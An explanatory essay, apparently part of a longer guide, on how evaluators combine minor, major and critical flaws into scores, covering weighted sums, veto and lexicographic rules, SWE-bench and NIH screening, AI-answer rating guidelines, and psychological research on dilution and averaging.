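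For the institution in the table, the curve accounts for 94.5% of the variation in the seven answers and a proportional rule for only 4.4%. This comparison overstates the curve's advantage, because a proportional rule has to start at zero. A straight line that can start anywhere accounts for 78%. The first four answers also fit a rule of one error per page exactly, so all the evidence for a curve comes from the three longest samples. The managers were imagining texts rather than judging them, and the instruction not to calculate may have suggested that proportional answers were unwelcome. Still, the buyer's complaint about long samples came from real evaluations and also supports a curve.

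The logarithmic model changes how many points a text can have before it fails, but it still adds the points up and keeps the severity ratio the designers chose. If A and B are equally long, A still has 8 points and B still has 5.

The proposed explanations matter more for A and B than the formula does, and they conflict. Lommel and colleagues attribute the strictness to priming, meaning each error makes readers more alert to the next. Gladkoff and colleagues appeal partly to the Weber–Fechner law, an old finding that people notice a given change less when the stimulus is already strong. By that analogy, another error matters less in a text that already has several. They add that repeated interruptions wear readers down, which, like priming, would make later errors matter more. If priming is right, A's eighth nit should hurt more than its first, and a total of 8 is too low. If the Weber–Fechner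 analogy is right, the total is too high. A survey about acceptable numbers of errors can't settle this because it doesn't measure how much worse each additional error makes a text seem.

The survey also focused on minor errors, because major and critical ones are rarer and a few of them can decide whether a text is acceptable. Gladkoff and colleagues do not determine how tolerance for severe errors changes with the length of the text, and suggest that such errors may need separate decision rules.

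## Rules and instructions that let one serious flaw decide

Designers who want a separate rule for severe errors have three main options. They can let the worst flaw set the score, fail any work with a flaw above a severity threshold, or compare pieces of work on critical flaws before anything else. None of these veto rules needs a severity ratio, but they don't all rank answers A to D the same way.

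### Maximum, gate and lexicographic order

Number the severity levels 1 for minor, 2 for major and 3 for critical. Under the maximum rule, a piece of work is as bad as its worst flaw:

Overall severity = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

Each s is the level of one flaw. A gets 1, B gets 2, and C and D both get 3. Only the order of these numbers matters, so replacing them with 1, 5 and 25 would not change the ranking. The number of flaws doesn't matter either, so A would still get 1 if the programmer fixed seven of its eight nits.

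A gate turns the worst flaw into a pass or a fail:

Fail if max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ) ≥ t

Here t is the lowest level that the designers reject. If they set t at critical, A and B pass while C and D fail. If they set it at major, only A passes. A gate doesn't rank the answers that pass, so designers often add a second rule to rank them. If they add the weighted sum with penalties of 1 and 5, B beats A when both pass, just as it did without the gate, because B's total penalty is 5 and A's is 8.

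A lexicographic rule orders pieces of work the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. The rater compares the number of critical flaws, and the work with fewer ranks higher. If the numbers are equal, the rater compares major flaws, and then minor ones if those are equal too. Written as counts of critical, major and minor flaws, A is (0, 0, 8), B is (0, 1, 0), C is (1, 0, 0) and D is (1, 0, 6). A beats B because it has no major flaws, and it would still win however many minor flaws it had. C beats D because they tie on critical and major flaws and C has fewer minor ones.

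| Rule | Result for the four answers |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum (1, 5, 25) | B, A, C, D |
| Maximum | A, B, then C and D tied |
| Gate at critical | A and B pass, C and D fail |
| Gate at major | A passes, the others fail |
| Gate at critical, then weighted sum | B, A; C and D fail |
| Lexicographic | A, B, C, D |

The lexicographic rule separates all four answers, but it can give strange results, such as ranking a translation with a typo in every sentence above one with a single mistranslated clause. Like a weighted sum, it also depends on how the reviewer divides up the flaws. If C's missing check counts as two critical flaws and D's as one, C becomes (2, 0, 0) and falls behind D. Splitting a flaw doesn't change the result under the maximum rule or a gate.

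### When a weighted sum gives the same order

Suppose that no answer can have more than nine flaws at any level. Penalties of 1, 10 and 100 then reproduce the lexicographic order exactly, because the total is a number whose digits are the three counts. A has 008 points, B has 010, C has 100 and D has 106. If N is the largest possible number of flaws at each level, these weights always work:

Minor weight = 1, major weight = N + 1, critical weight = (N + 1)²

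MQM's default weights of 1, 5 and 25 fit this pattern with N = 4. They give the lexicographic order as long as each piece of work has at most four minor and four major flaws. A loses to B because it has eight minor flaws. Freitag and colleagues set a limit of five errors per segment, so any major weight above 5 would have made the order lexicographic within a segment.

If the number of flaws is unlimited, no fixed weights can ensure that one major flaw always outweighs the minor ones. If a minor flaw adds 1 penalty point and a major flaw adds w, an answer with more than w minor flaws gets a higher penalty than an answer with one major flaw. Dividing the penalty by length also removes this guarantee, even when the counts are limited, because a critical flaw then adds less to the penalty of a longer program.

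A single score can still follow the lexicographic order if each extra minor flaw adds a smaller penalty than the one before. For example, an answer with y major and x minor flaws could get a penalty of y + x/(x + 1). A, with eight minor flaws, gets 0.89, and B, with one major flaw, gets 1. The part for minor flaws never reaches 1, so no number of them can raise A's penalty to B's. But the differences soon become tiny. A ninth minor flaw would add only 0.01 to A's penalty, which a rater who gives whole-number scores can't express.

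### Zero tolerance for critical defects

MQM scorecards often combine penalty points with a rule that one critical error fails the translation, whatever its score. The 1,000-word program with C's flaw scored 97.5 under the per-word formula, so it would meet a pass mark of 95 but fail under this rule.

Manufacturers and their customers use gates in acceptance sampling, where a buyer inspects some of the units in a shipment to decide whether to accept or reject all of them. Dodge, who devised the early demerit system at Bell, also helped develop this method. The American military standard MIL-STD-105 classed each defective unit by its worst defect, so a unit with one critical and five minor defects counted as critical. Buyers then set a separate limit for each class. Importers of consumer goods commonly accept no critical defects and set quality limits of 2.5% for major defects and 4% for minor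 ones. With those limits and a sample of 125 units, the standard tables call for rejecting the shipment if eight units have major defects or eleven have minor ones. A single unit with a critical defect is also enough to reject it.

Because each class has its own limit, a good result in one can't make up for a bad result in another. This leads to odd decisions near the limits. A sample with seven major and ten minor defective units passes, while one with eleven minor defective units and no other defective units fails, even though the second sample would do better under any weighted sum that penalises a major defect at least as much as a minor one.

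A shipment can pass a zero-tolerance rule and still contain critical defects, because only a sample is inspected. If a share p of the units in a large shipment have critical defects, a random sample of n units contains none of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A sample of 125 therefore misses all of them 28% of the time when 1% of units have a critical defect, and 88% of the time when 0.1% do. A veto based on a critique has a similar weakness, because it depends on the reviewer finding the flaw.

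### How OpenAI screened a coding benchmark

SWE-bench tests how well AI models fix real problems in open-source software. The model is given a description of the problem and the program's code, and its fix counts if it passes hidden tests. Some of these tests rejected correct fixes. One required a warning with the exact wording that the programmers had chosen in a discussion the model wasn't given.

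OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on two questions: whether the description left out too much, and whether the tests could reject valid solutions. OpenAI treated ratings of 0 and 1 as minor and ratings of 2 and 3 as severe. It took the highest of the three ratings on each question and applied a gate:

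Remove the task if max(r₁, r₂, r₃) ≥ 2 on either question

One developer could therefore remove a task that the other two considered sound. OpenAI also removed tasks for which developers had reported other major problems. Altogether, 68.3% of the tasks failed the screening. Developers flagged the descriptions of 38.3% of the tasks and the tests of 61.1%, so at least 31% must have failed on both.

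OpenAI used the highest of the three developers' ratings because people easily miss problems, and it acknowledged that this rule would remove some good tasks. Suppose that each developer wrongly gives a severe rating to 10% of sound tasks on each question, and that the developers' mistakes are independent. Taking the highest rating would remove 47% of the sound tasks, while requiring two of the three developers to agree would remove about 5.5%. But if each developer overlooks 40% of severe flaws, taking the highest rating would miss only 6% of those flaws, while the two-out-of-three rule would miss 35%.

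The screening worked less well than the calculation that assumed independent mistakes would suggest. Partly because three people had checked each task, the research group Epoch AI had estimated that 5% to 10% of the remaining tasks were flawed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 tasks, out of the 500 in the final set, that one of OpenAI's models did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks. Even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, 16% of the set would be flawed.

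In one of those tasks, the tests required a specific function name that the description never mentioned. Three developers can easily all miss a flaw like this if they read the official solution and find its choices natural. They may also have noticed the problem and rated it a 1, which would have kept the task in. OpenAI doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark because of these flaws and because leading models had seen some of the tasks during training. It recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the newer benchmark's tasks are broken. Five engineers reviewed each suspect task and again rated the severity of its flaws. This time, they sent disagreements for further review instead of using the harshest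 rating.

### The NIH scoring chart

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, has given reviewers a chart that links scores to the severity of an application's weaknesses. In NIH's *Scoring System and Procedure* (2012), the scores run from 1 (best) to 9 (worst).

| Score | Weaknesses |
|---|---|
| 1 | Essentially none |
| 2 | Negligible |
| 3 | Only some minor |
| 4 | Numerous minor |
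| 5 | At least one moderate |
| 6 | Some moderate |
| 7 | At least one major |
| 8 | A few major |
| 9 | Numerous major |

Taken literally, the chart is close to a lexicographic rule. The worst weakness determines the range of possible scores, and the number of weaknesses that severe determines the score within that range. Minor weaknesses alone can't make an application's score worse than 4. A would get 4 and B would get 7, the reverse of their order under MQM's default weights. C and D would also get 7, because the chart has no level above major and D's nits wouldn't count.

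The chart also describes strengths, and the accompanying instructions let strengths offset weaknesses more than the chart does. NIH told reviewers to consider the importance of strengths and weaknesses as well as their number. It gave the example of a major strength that outweighs many minor weaknesses, but no example of a strength that outweighs a major weakness.

The definitions also make the chart partly circular. A minor weakness is easy to address and "does not substantially lessen impact", while a major one "severely limits impact". Since the overall score is also a judgment of the project's likely impact, a reviewer has to decide how much a weakness should affect the overall judgment before labelling it. A reviewer who already wants to give an application a 3 can justify that score by calling its weaknesses minor.

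If an application had a serious ethical problem, such as inadequate protection of study participants, an NIH review panel could vote not to recommend it for further consideration, and NIH then couldn't fund it. The vote required a majority, so a single reviewer could not reject an application the way a single developer could remove a SWE-bench task.

The current review framework has a veto that works in one direction. In its guide for reviewers, NIH (2025) instructs them to score the importance of the research and the rigour of its methods separately, and not to average the two. The score for importance limits the overall score:

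Overall score ≥ importance score (1 is best)

An application with a 4 for importance can't score better than 4 overall, however good its methods are. Weak methods can make the score worse, but the reviewer decides by how much. If an application gets 2 for importance and 6 for rigour, a maximum rule would give it 6, but an NIH reviewer could give it 4. In training slides, NIH (2025) explains that a gap in the team's expertise doesn't automatically put an application in the low range either.

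The guide also says reviewers must base scores from 1 to 3 on strengths, "not merely the absence of weaknesses", so a spotless but dull application doesn't earn a top score. Reviewers should write about what drove their assessment and leave out minor points. But NIAID, one of NIH's institutes, warns applicants in *Scoring & Summary Statements* that lots of typos and inconsistencies can hurt their score. An applicant could therefore get a worse score because of flaws that no reviewer mentions.

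### Instructions for rating AI answers and web pages

In 2022, OpenAI published its labeling instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT trained on people's preferences. In the final evaluations, labelers usually had to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. They could make an exception if one answer was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about something high-stakes, such as medical or legal advice. Greater helpfulness therefore could not make up for a serious flaw in truthfulness or harmlessness. The exception could not have put C ahead of A, since exposing other people's files is more than slightly harmful.

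OpenAI had used a different order when collecting the training data, telling labelers to put helpfulness to the user first. Labelers could therefore prefer a helpful but less truthful answer when producing training data and rank it lower in the evaluation.

About 16,000 contractors use Google's Search Quality Rater Guidelines (current edition September 2025) to rate web pages, according to *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026). Raters first check whether a page has a deceptive or harmful purpose. If it does, they give it the lowest grade, whatever its strengths. Otherwise, they weigh its content, its reputation and the experience, expertise, authority and trustworthiness behind it, so strengths can offset weaknesses. They then choose from five grades, with half-steps in between.

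Raters must also give an untrustworthy page a low assessment for these four qualities together, however expert its creator may be. The guidelines give the example of a financial scam by a highly experienced scammer. Under the same guidelines, convincing reports of fraud count heavily against a business's reputation, but a single encounter with a rude clerk shouldn't count at all.

Raters also grade how well a page meets the searcher's need. A page that answers the wrong question can fail on this scale no matter how good it is. Rijo explains that Google then pools ratings across many searches into a score from 0 to 100. The veto is much weaker in this pooled score, because better results elsewhere can make up for one terrible page. A Google executive estimated that losing Wikipedia entirely would lower the score by only about half a point.

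### What a veto costs

The main argument for a veto is that some harms can't be offset. If C exposes a customer's medical records, its clear variable names don't reduce the harm to that customer.

But a rater who refuses to accept any risk of such a harm would have to reject everything, because any piece of work might contain a critical flaw that nobody has found. A workable veto needs a threshold for how likely the flaw must be, and choosing that threshold means weighing the harm against other things after all. Let p be the probability that the work really has a critical flaw, H the harm from accepting it if it does, and L the loss from rejecting it if it doesn't. Rejecting the work is better when:

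p × H > (1 − p) × L

If accepting flawed work does 20 times as much harm as rejecting sound work, the rater should reject the work whenever the probability that the flaw is real is above about 5%, so even an unreliable label can justify a veto. If it does only twice as much harm, the probability has to be above 33%. OpenAI could screen strictly because it needed only 500 tasks and had 1,699 to choose from, so losing a sound task did little harm. Wrongly rejecting a program matters more to a company that has only two to choose from.

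Under a veto rule, a wrong label can make good work fail or let a dangerous answer pass. If the reviewer mislabels one of A's nits as major, A becomes (0, 1, 7) and drops behind B in the lexicographic order. If the reviewer labels it critical, A falls from first place to last. The default MQM weights would also put A last in that case, with 32 points against D's 31, so a steep weighted sum offers little protection against the worst labeling mistakes.

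Longer work is also less likely to pass a gate. If each function in a program independently has a 1% chance of containing a critical flaw, about 63% of programs with 100 functions will contain at least one. A gate that rejects any program with a critical flaw would therefore reject most large programs if reviewers found every flaw.

A gate also leaves the work that fails it unranked. If every answer to a request has a critical flaw, the gate gives the rater no reason to prefer the least dangerous one, and a model trained on the ratings doesn't learn to prefer it either. A lexicographic rule would still rank some of these answers by comparing their remaining flaws, but it would treat a narrow security hole and a wide one as equal if both had the same label.

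Losing a ranking matters less when the ranking was unreliable. NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) proposes to stop releasing final scores and report only whether an application was in the top quarter, in the next quarter or below that, partly because scores are imperfect at telling applications apart. Panels would still calculate the scores, so NIH would have the ranking but not release it.

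Some vetoes last only until the author fixes the problem. NIAID tells applicants that certain codes in a review bar an award until the applicant resolves the issue. The application then keeps its score and can proceed. The same approach would suit C, since its programmer could add the missing check and keep the rest of the code. But a rater choosing between finished answers can only reject it.

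## Why minor flaws can make a serious one seem milder

Every rule applied to the four answers so far puts D level with C or below it, because D has the same security hole plus six minor flaws. But people who go by their general impression of a list of flaws sometimes rate an answer like D above one like C, because the extra minor flaws make the whole seem less bad. Psychologists call this effect dilution.

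### Adding and averaging

The psychologist Norman Anderson studied how people judge a stranger from a few adjectives. Participants read the adjectives and rated how likeable the person seemed, and Anderson compared two models of how they might combine the words. In the adding model, each item shifts the impression by its own amount:

Impression = w₀s₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each s is the value of one item, such as how likeable an adjective makes someone sound, and each w is the weight that the reader gives it. Birnbaum (1974) describes the first term, w₀s₀, as the impression a reader would have without any information. The averaging model divides the same sum by the total weight:

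Impression = (w₀s₀ + w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ) ÷ (w₀ + w₁ + … + wₙ)

The adding model has the same form as the weighted sum in translation scoring, but it describes how people judge without a formula. Under adding, every flaw, however mild, makes the impression worse. Under averaging, a new flaw moves the impression towards its own severity, so it makes the impression worse only if it is more severe than the impression so far. Birnbaum (1972) discusses the case of someone who has pocketed a tip and poisoned a dog. A reader who averages would judge this person slightly less harshly than if the reader knew only about the poisoning.

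The table applies both models to the four answers, with severities of 1, 5 and 25. Higher numbers are worse.

| Model | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | 8 | 5 | 25 | 31 |
| Averaging, equal weights, no initial impression | 1 | 5 | 25 | 4.4 |
| Averaging, with an initial impression of 0 that weighs as much as one flaw | 0.9 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 3.9 |
| Averaging, each flaw's weight equal to its severity | 1 | 5 | 25 | 20.4 |

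With equal weights, D's average is 31 ÷ 7, or about 4.4. D therefore seems much milder than C, although it is strictly worse, and it even seems milder than B, whose only flaw is major. Including an initial impression in the average makes B seem milder than D again. It also makes the number of flaws matter a little, since an answer with one nit would average 0.5 and A, with eight, averages 0.9. But no number of nits can bring the average to 1, so a rater who averages this way will never rank A below B.

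Giving severe flaws more weight, as in the last row, narrows the gap between C and D, but the two would be equal only if the nits had no weight.

### Six experiments on drug advertisements

American advertisements for prescription drugs list trivial side effects alongside grave ones because the Food and Drug Administration requires them to cover both. *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct to Consumer Drug Advertisements* (Sivanathan and Kakkar, 2017) reports six experiments, with 3,059 US participants, on how the trivial side effects affect people's view of the list.

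In the first experiment, 804 people listened to a real commercial for Cymbalta, a drug for depression. Half heard all 78 seconds. The rest heard a 75-second version from which the researchers had cut three minor side effects: nausea, dry mouth and constipation. Everyone then rated how serious and how harmful the side effects were, on a scale from 1 to 7. Ratings averaged 5.43 for the full commercial and 5.62 for the shorter one, so people who heard about more side effects thought them less severe.

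The later experiments used written material, and each again compared a full list with a list of major side effects only.

| Drug and format | Participants | Full list | Major only | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cymbalta, audio commercial | 804 | 5.43 | 5.62 | 0.17 |
| Lunesta, print advertisement | 400 | 4.09 | 4.41 | 0.25 |
| Abilify, one-page fact box | 399 | 5.33 | 5.74 | 0.37 |
| Concerta, advertisement text | 452 | 5.13 | 5.47 | 0.30 |
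| Xylopinol (an invented drug), short description | 400 | 5.52 | 5.85 | 0.33 |

The effect size d is the difference between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. When the sixth experiment, which appears in a supplement, is included, the pooled effect is small, at 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.203 to 0.366). If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who saw the full list would give the lower severity rating about 58% of the time.

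Inattention doesn't explain the Cymbalta result, because people who heard the full commercial remembered more of the major side effects than those who heard the shorter version (3.18 on average, against 2.78). People who heard the shorter version tended to rate the drug as more dangerous if they recalled more major side effects, but recall made almost no difference among those who heard the full version. Order doesn't explain the results either, because severity ratings in a separate test were about the same whether the minor side effects came before or after the major ones.

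The effect is too small for people to be averaging with equal weights. Xylopinol had four major side effects (memory loss, depression, severe liver problems and suicidal thoughts), and the full list added headache and dry mouth. A plain average would match the observed drop only if people rated headache and dry mouth at nearly 4.9 out of 7. If people would have rated them at 2, each must have had about a fifth of the weight of a major side effect. The plain average, which lowers the impression from 25 for C to 4.4 for D, therefore overstates how much dilution to expect.

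How severe the side effects seem is different from how good the drug seems, which is closer to an overall judgment. Sivanathan and Kakkar also asked participants how likely they would be to buy the drug, how effective it would be and how much it should cost. In the Cymbalta, Lunesta and Xylopinol experiments, the full list had no significant direct effect on these answers. The researchers report an indirect effect: the full list made the side effects seem milder, and people who thought them milder liked the drug more. The first link comes from random assignment, but the second is only a correlation. The researchers write in Scientific American's *How Drug Company Ads Downplay Risks* that the milder impression led people to prefer the drug and made them willing to pay more for it, but the direct comparisons don't support a claim that strong. Nits could therefore make D's flaws look milder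 on the whole without making a rater find D any more acceptable.

### Major side effects in bold red

A third group of 204 people in the Xylopinol experiment read the full list with the major side effects in large bold red type and the minor ones in ordinary black. Their average severity rating was 5.84, almost the same as the 5.85 from people who saw only the major side effects. Sivanathan and Kakkar conclude that people average less when they can mentally separate the serious items from the trivial ones.

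A visible severity label might help raters in the same way. If the reviewer marks D's missing check "critical" and lists it apart from the six nits, the rater has less reason to average them together. But nobody in the experiment saw the major side effects alone in bold red, so we can't rule out that bold red type makes any side effect look more dangerous. In that case, the type raised the ratings by about as much as the minor side effects lowered them, and participants were still averaging.

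Labels also differ from red type in that every comment in a labelled critique has one, while the red type drew attention only to the major side effects. This could matter because a rater who reads six comments marked "minor" sees six reminders that most of the list is mild.

### The first dilution studies

Early research on dilution used irrelevant facts rather than weak ones. In experiments that Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Richard Lemley published in 1981, participants predicted a student's average grade. Participants who knew only that the student studied 3 hours a week, or 31, made extreme predictions. When they also learned facts that other people had judged useless for predicting grades, such as how many plants the student kept, their predictions were less extreme.

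Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, repeated the experiment with 160 Berkeley students and told them that the average grade was about 3.0. When participants knew only how many hours a student studied, their predictions of the student's grade differed from 3.0 by an average of 0.58 points. When they also read details such as that the student was cheerful and played tennis, the difference shrank to 0.32, even though the instructions allowed them to ignore anything they didn't find useful.

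Other participants expected to explain their thinking in a recorded interview, and they diluted much more. Their predictions differed from 3.0 by 0.62 points without the irrelevant facts and by only 0.11 with them. In their notes, they tried hard to find meaning in the extra details. One decided that the student's cheerfulness was a sign of superficiality, and therefore of poor grades. When the extra facts were relevant and pointed the same way, these participants made bolder predictions than the others, so expecting an interview did not simply make people cautious. Each of these averages comes from only about 20 people, but a second task, about child abuse, gave a similar pattern. Raters who must justify their scores may therefore be more prone to dilution, because they try to use everything on the list.

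Dilution by minor flaws is stranger than dilution by irrelevant facts, because a minor flaw should make a judgment slightly more negative, while an irrelevant fact should not change it at all. The explanations researchers have proposed for dilution by minor flaws have different consequences for D.

Nisbett's team thought people judge by resemblance. A student who studies three hours a week fits the picture of someone with bad grades, but details about tennis and house plants make him fit it less well. In *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, Peters and Rothbart conclude from two experiments that irrelevant details can also strengthen a judgment if they fit the picture. D's unused import and missing description fit the picture of careless code, so they might make its security hole look worse.

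*The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes part of the effect to people's usual assumption in conversation that whatever they are told is relevant. A rater might reason that a reviewer who bothers to mention quotation marks must think they matter.

Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues (2020), in *A dilution effect without dilution*, found the usual pattern in five experiments but traced it to a different mistake. In an earlier version of the work, *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect*, people saw simple visual stimuli and judged how strongly each piece of evidence favoured one conclusion over another. They judged the mixed evidence accurately but overrated the strong evidence when they saw it alone, because they mishandled the missing evidence.

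That explanation would mean that raters score C too harshly, rather than D too generously. It might be reasonable to rate C lower if the critique could be incomplete. A reviewer who reports only one security hole may have stopped reading there, whereas one who also lists a misspelled word has evidently looked at the details. Similarly, readers of a drug advertisement that lists four grave side effects and no trivial ones may suspect that the list is incomplete. The four-answer example rules this out by assuming that every list is complete, but raters usually can't assume that.

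### The presenter's paradox

A reviewer who reports a security hole along with six minor flaws may expect the minor flaws to strengthen the case against the code. Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz (2011), in *The Presenter's Paradox*, tested whether people who assemble a package can predict how others will judge it. Participants acting as presenters chose whether to add a lesser item to a better or stronger one. Those acting as evaluators saw and judged only one version.

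| Package | Judgment without the lesser item | Judgment with it | Presenters who included it |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPod and cover, with or without one free song | $242 | $177 | 11 of 12 |
| Hotel with a five-star pool, with or without a three-star restaurant | $109 a night | $92 a night | 54 of 75 |
| $750 fine for littering, with or without two hours of community service | severity 5.83 out of 7 | 5.22 | 25 of 29 |
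| $1,750 scholarship, with or without $15 for textbooks | generosity 4.29 out of 7 | 3.34 | 32 of 50 |

The littering study is the closest to a list of flaws, because both items are unpleasant and evaluators judge how severe they are together. The presenters were government employees and the evaluators were 112 students. The drop of 0.61 points is about 0.44 standard deviations, larger than any effect in the drug experiments. But several samples were small. The iPod prices came from 42 people whose offers varied widely, so a free song probably does not really take $65 off the value of an iPod.

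In another of their studies, Weaver and colleagues told some evaluators to form a general impression of the scholarship offer and others to memorise each component. Those forming a general impression were less happy with the offer when it included the extra $15 for textbooks (4.85 out of 7) than when it didn't (6.00). For those memorising the components, the textbook money made no significant difference (6.69 with it, 6.44 without). The study had only 45 evaluators, but the result fits the idea that reading item by item weakens averaging.

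MQM calculates the total by adding up a penalty for each error, so extra minor errors can't improve it. Under ESA, raters mark the errors one by one but choose the final score themselves. Marking the errors may encourage raters to add up their severity, but they could still average it, which would let minor errors make a serious one seem milder.

### When more flaws do make things worse

Adding weaker arguments to a strong one can lower or raise support. In *The paradox of argument strength*, Obermaier and Koch (2024) gave people arguments for a public project or a medical check-up and measured their support on a five-point scale. Adding three weak arguments to a strong one lowered support for a new railway line from 3.75 to 3.47. Adding three supposedly weak arguments raised support for the renovation of a cultural centre from 3.88 to 4.22. Readers had rated the weak arguments for the cultural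 centre as fairly good, so Obermaier and Koch suspected that only very weak arguments dilute a strong one.

They tested this idea with the check-up. Average support was 3.56 with the strong argument alone. Adding three very weak arguments, such as the chance to get out of one's daily routine, lowered it to 3.11, while adding three moderately strong ones raised it to 4.07. The groups had only 36 to 45 people each, and the weak arguments always came first.

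Averaging can explain both results if people start with an initial impression. Suppose a rater's good first impression of an answer weighs as much as five flaws. C then gets 25 ÷ 6, or about 4.2. Adding another major flaw would raise this to 4.3, as it should, but adding a nit would lower it to 3.7, even though the answer has become worse.

People may also add when the things they are judging naturally add up. In *Adding and Averaging Effects in Impression Formation*, participants judged economic status from sets of incomes. They judged the set with the higher sum to be richer when the incomes belonged to one person or family, but the set with the higher average to be richer when the incomes belonged to separate members of a group. By analogy, a rater may add up A's eight nits when judging how long it would take to repair, but average them when judging how well written it is.

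The number of flaws can also influence a judgment more directly. People often use the number of pieces to estimate the total amount, which psychologists call the numerosity heuristic. A hurried rater who sees eight comments on A and one on B may decide that A is worse before reading any of them. The heuristic counteracts dilution for C and D, where the longer list really is worse, but it can produce the wrong ranking for A and B, depending on the severity ratio.

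Dilution is also limited because, according to Mellers, Richardson and Birnbaum (1992), unfavourable information about a person tends to count for more than favourable or neutral information. People rate someone with one good and one bad trait nearly as low as someone with two bad ones. This helps explain why C's short, clear code may do little to make up for its security hole. Every item in a critique is negative, though, so the finding applies to a mix of minor and critical flaws only if people also give more weight to the worse of two flaws.

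Even then, some dilution can remain, as in the table's last row, where D gets 20.4 and C gets 25. *The Moral Dilution Effect* (2025) found dilution in judgments of moral character across four studies with 2,535 participants. Irrelevant details made good people seem less good and bad people seem less bad, and the effect was more robust for bad people.

### From the public to trained raters

Most participants in these experiments were students or people recruited online. They typically read a few items once, without definitions of minor and major, practice cases or a scoring scheme. Professional translators and programmers often have all of these. If a rater must score any item with a critical flaw below 20, six minor flaws can't raise the score much, and a rater who gives both C and D a zero can't show any dilution.

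Expertise in programming may not by itself prevent dilution. In *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information* (Weaver and Garcia, 2018), law professors assessed candidates for a teaching post. When they judged a candidate in isolation, adding some middle-ranking publications to a more prestigious one lowered their assessment. These professors knew the subject thoroughly, but they were judging strengths rather than flaws and had not learned a common scheme for combining them. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well training in a scoring scheme would work.

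### One answer at a time or two side by side

When the law professors compared two candidates directly, the additional publications made the same candidate look better rather than worse. Across four studies, Weaver and Garcia found that people average the information when they judge one thing alone and add it up when they compare two. In one of the studies, each additional mild item lowered the impression by a similar amount in separate judgments and raised it by a similar amount in comparisons.

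Krüger and colleagues also found in three experiments (*The Presenter's Paradox Revisited*, 2014) that people liked a product bundle more when they compared it directly with the same product without the extra item. They suggest that comparison draws attention to whatever is unique to one option.

A rater who sees C and D side by side should therefore easily prefer C, because both have the same security hole and D's six nits are the only difference. Dilution is a greater risk when different raters score C and D separately. However, real pairs of answers rarely share their worst flaw, and neither study shows what happens when two critiques have nothing in common.

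Comparisons can also change how much the most important attribute counts. In 1988, Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic described this "prominence effect". They asked participants to choose between two road-safety programmes. The first would reduce casualties to 500 a year and cost $55 million, while the second would reduce them to 570 and cost $12 million. Sixty-seven percent chose the first.

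Other participants did a matching task. They saw the same figures with one missing, and filled in the number that would make the two programmes equally attractive. Someone who wrote $40 million as the cost of the first programme, for example, must have found it too expensive at $55 million. By this measure, only 4% of participants preferred the first programme. The researchers argued that people look for a reason when they choose, and saving more lives is a good one, whereas matching forces them to work out how much they would pay for each life saved.

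For A and B, the matching question would ask the rater for the severity ratio, meaning how many minor flaws are as bad as one major flaw. A rater might answer five, which implies that B is better than A. Asked simply to choose between them, the same rater might pick A because it has no major flaw. Pairwise preferences may therefore favour the answer with no flaw labelled major more often than the rater's own severity ratio would.

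Scores might be less affected by prominence than choices are, but scoring differs from matching because a rater who gives A 60 points out of 100 never has to say how many nits equal one major flaw. The two effects of comparison also oppose each other here. If raters add up flaws when they see answers side by side, A's eight nits count in full, which favours B, while the prominence of the word "major" favours A.

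## The weights measured in raters' scores and choices

Raters who never state a severity ratio may still apply one, and researchers can estimate it from their judgments. They count the flaws in many pieces of work, look at the scores that raters gave, and calculate which weights would predict those scores best. Statisticians call this method regression. In its simplest form, it fits the equation

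Score = b₀ − b₁ × (minor flaws) − b₂ × (major flaws) + e

Here b₀ is the expected score of flawless work, b₁ and b₂ are the points by which each minor and major flaw lowers the score, and e is the part of the score not explained by flaws. The severity ratio is b₂ ÷ b₁. If a minor flaw lowers the score by 4 points and a major one by 20, the ratio is 5.

When raters choose between two answers instead of scoring them, researchers use logistic regression, which works with log-odds. If raters pick an answer with probability p, its odds are p ÷ (1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, and a 75% chance has log-odds of about 1.1. Effects add up on this scale, so two advantages that would each give an answer a 75% chance on their own give it log-odds of about 2.2 together, which is a 90% chance.

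### Translators' scores

ESA data are suitable here because the same person marks the errors in a translation and then scores it. Kocmi and colleagues found that the score correlated at −0.52 with the number of major errors and at −0.20 with the number of minor ones. Minor errors were about twice as common, so if each had lowered the score as much as a major error, their number would normally have had the stronger correlation.

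To estimate the ratio, the team gave minor errors a weight of 1, tried different weights for major errors, and kept the weight whose point totals correlated best with the translators' scores. The best weight was 4.8, close to MQM's usual 5, so answer B, which has one major flaw, still ranks above answer A, which has eight minor ones.

The translators' scores also correlated more strongly with the number of errors than with the number of errors per word. Dividing the count of major errors by passage length weakened the correlation from −0.52 to −0.37. This is evidence against dividing by length, at least for passages of a paragraph or less.

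But the translators may have learned the ratio from a tutorial they had to complete before they began, which prescribed scores for example translations. For a German sentence that means "The dog ran outside", they had to give 80% to a translation with "walked", a minor error, and 20% to one with "stayed inside", a major error. The first translation lost 20 points and the second lost 80, a ratio of 4. Another translation left out the dog, which the tutorial classed as a major error and scored at 5%. That 95-point deduction makes the ratio 4.75, so one would expect a fitted weight of about 4.8 from translators who simply remembered the tutorial.

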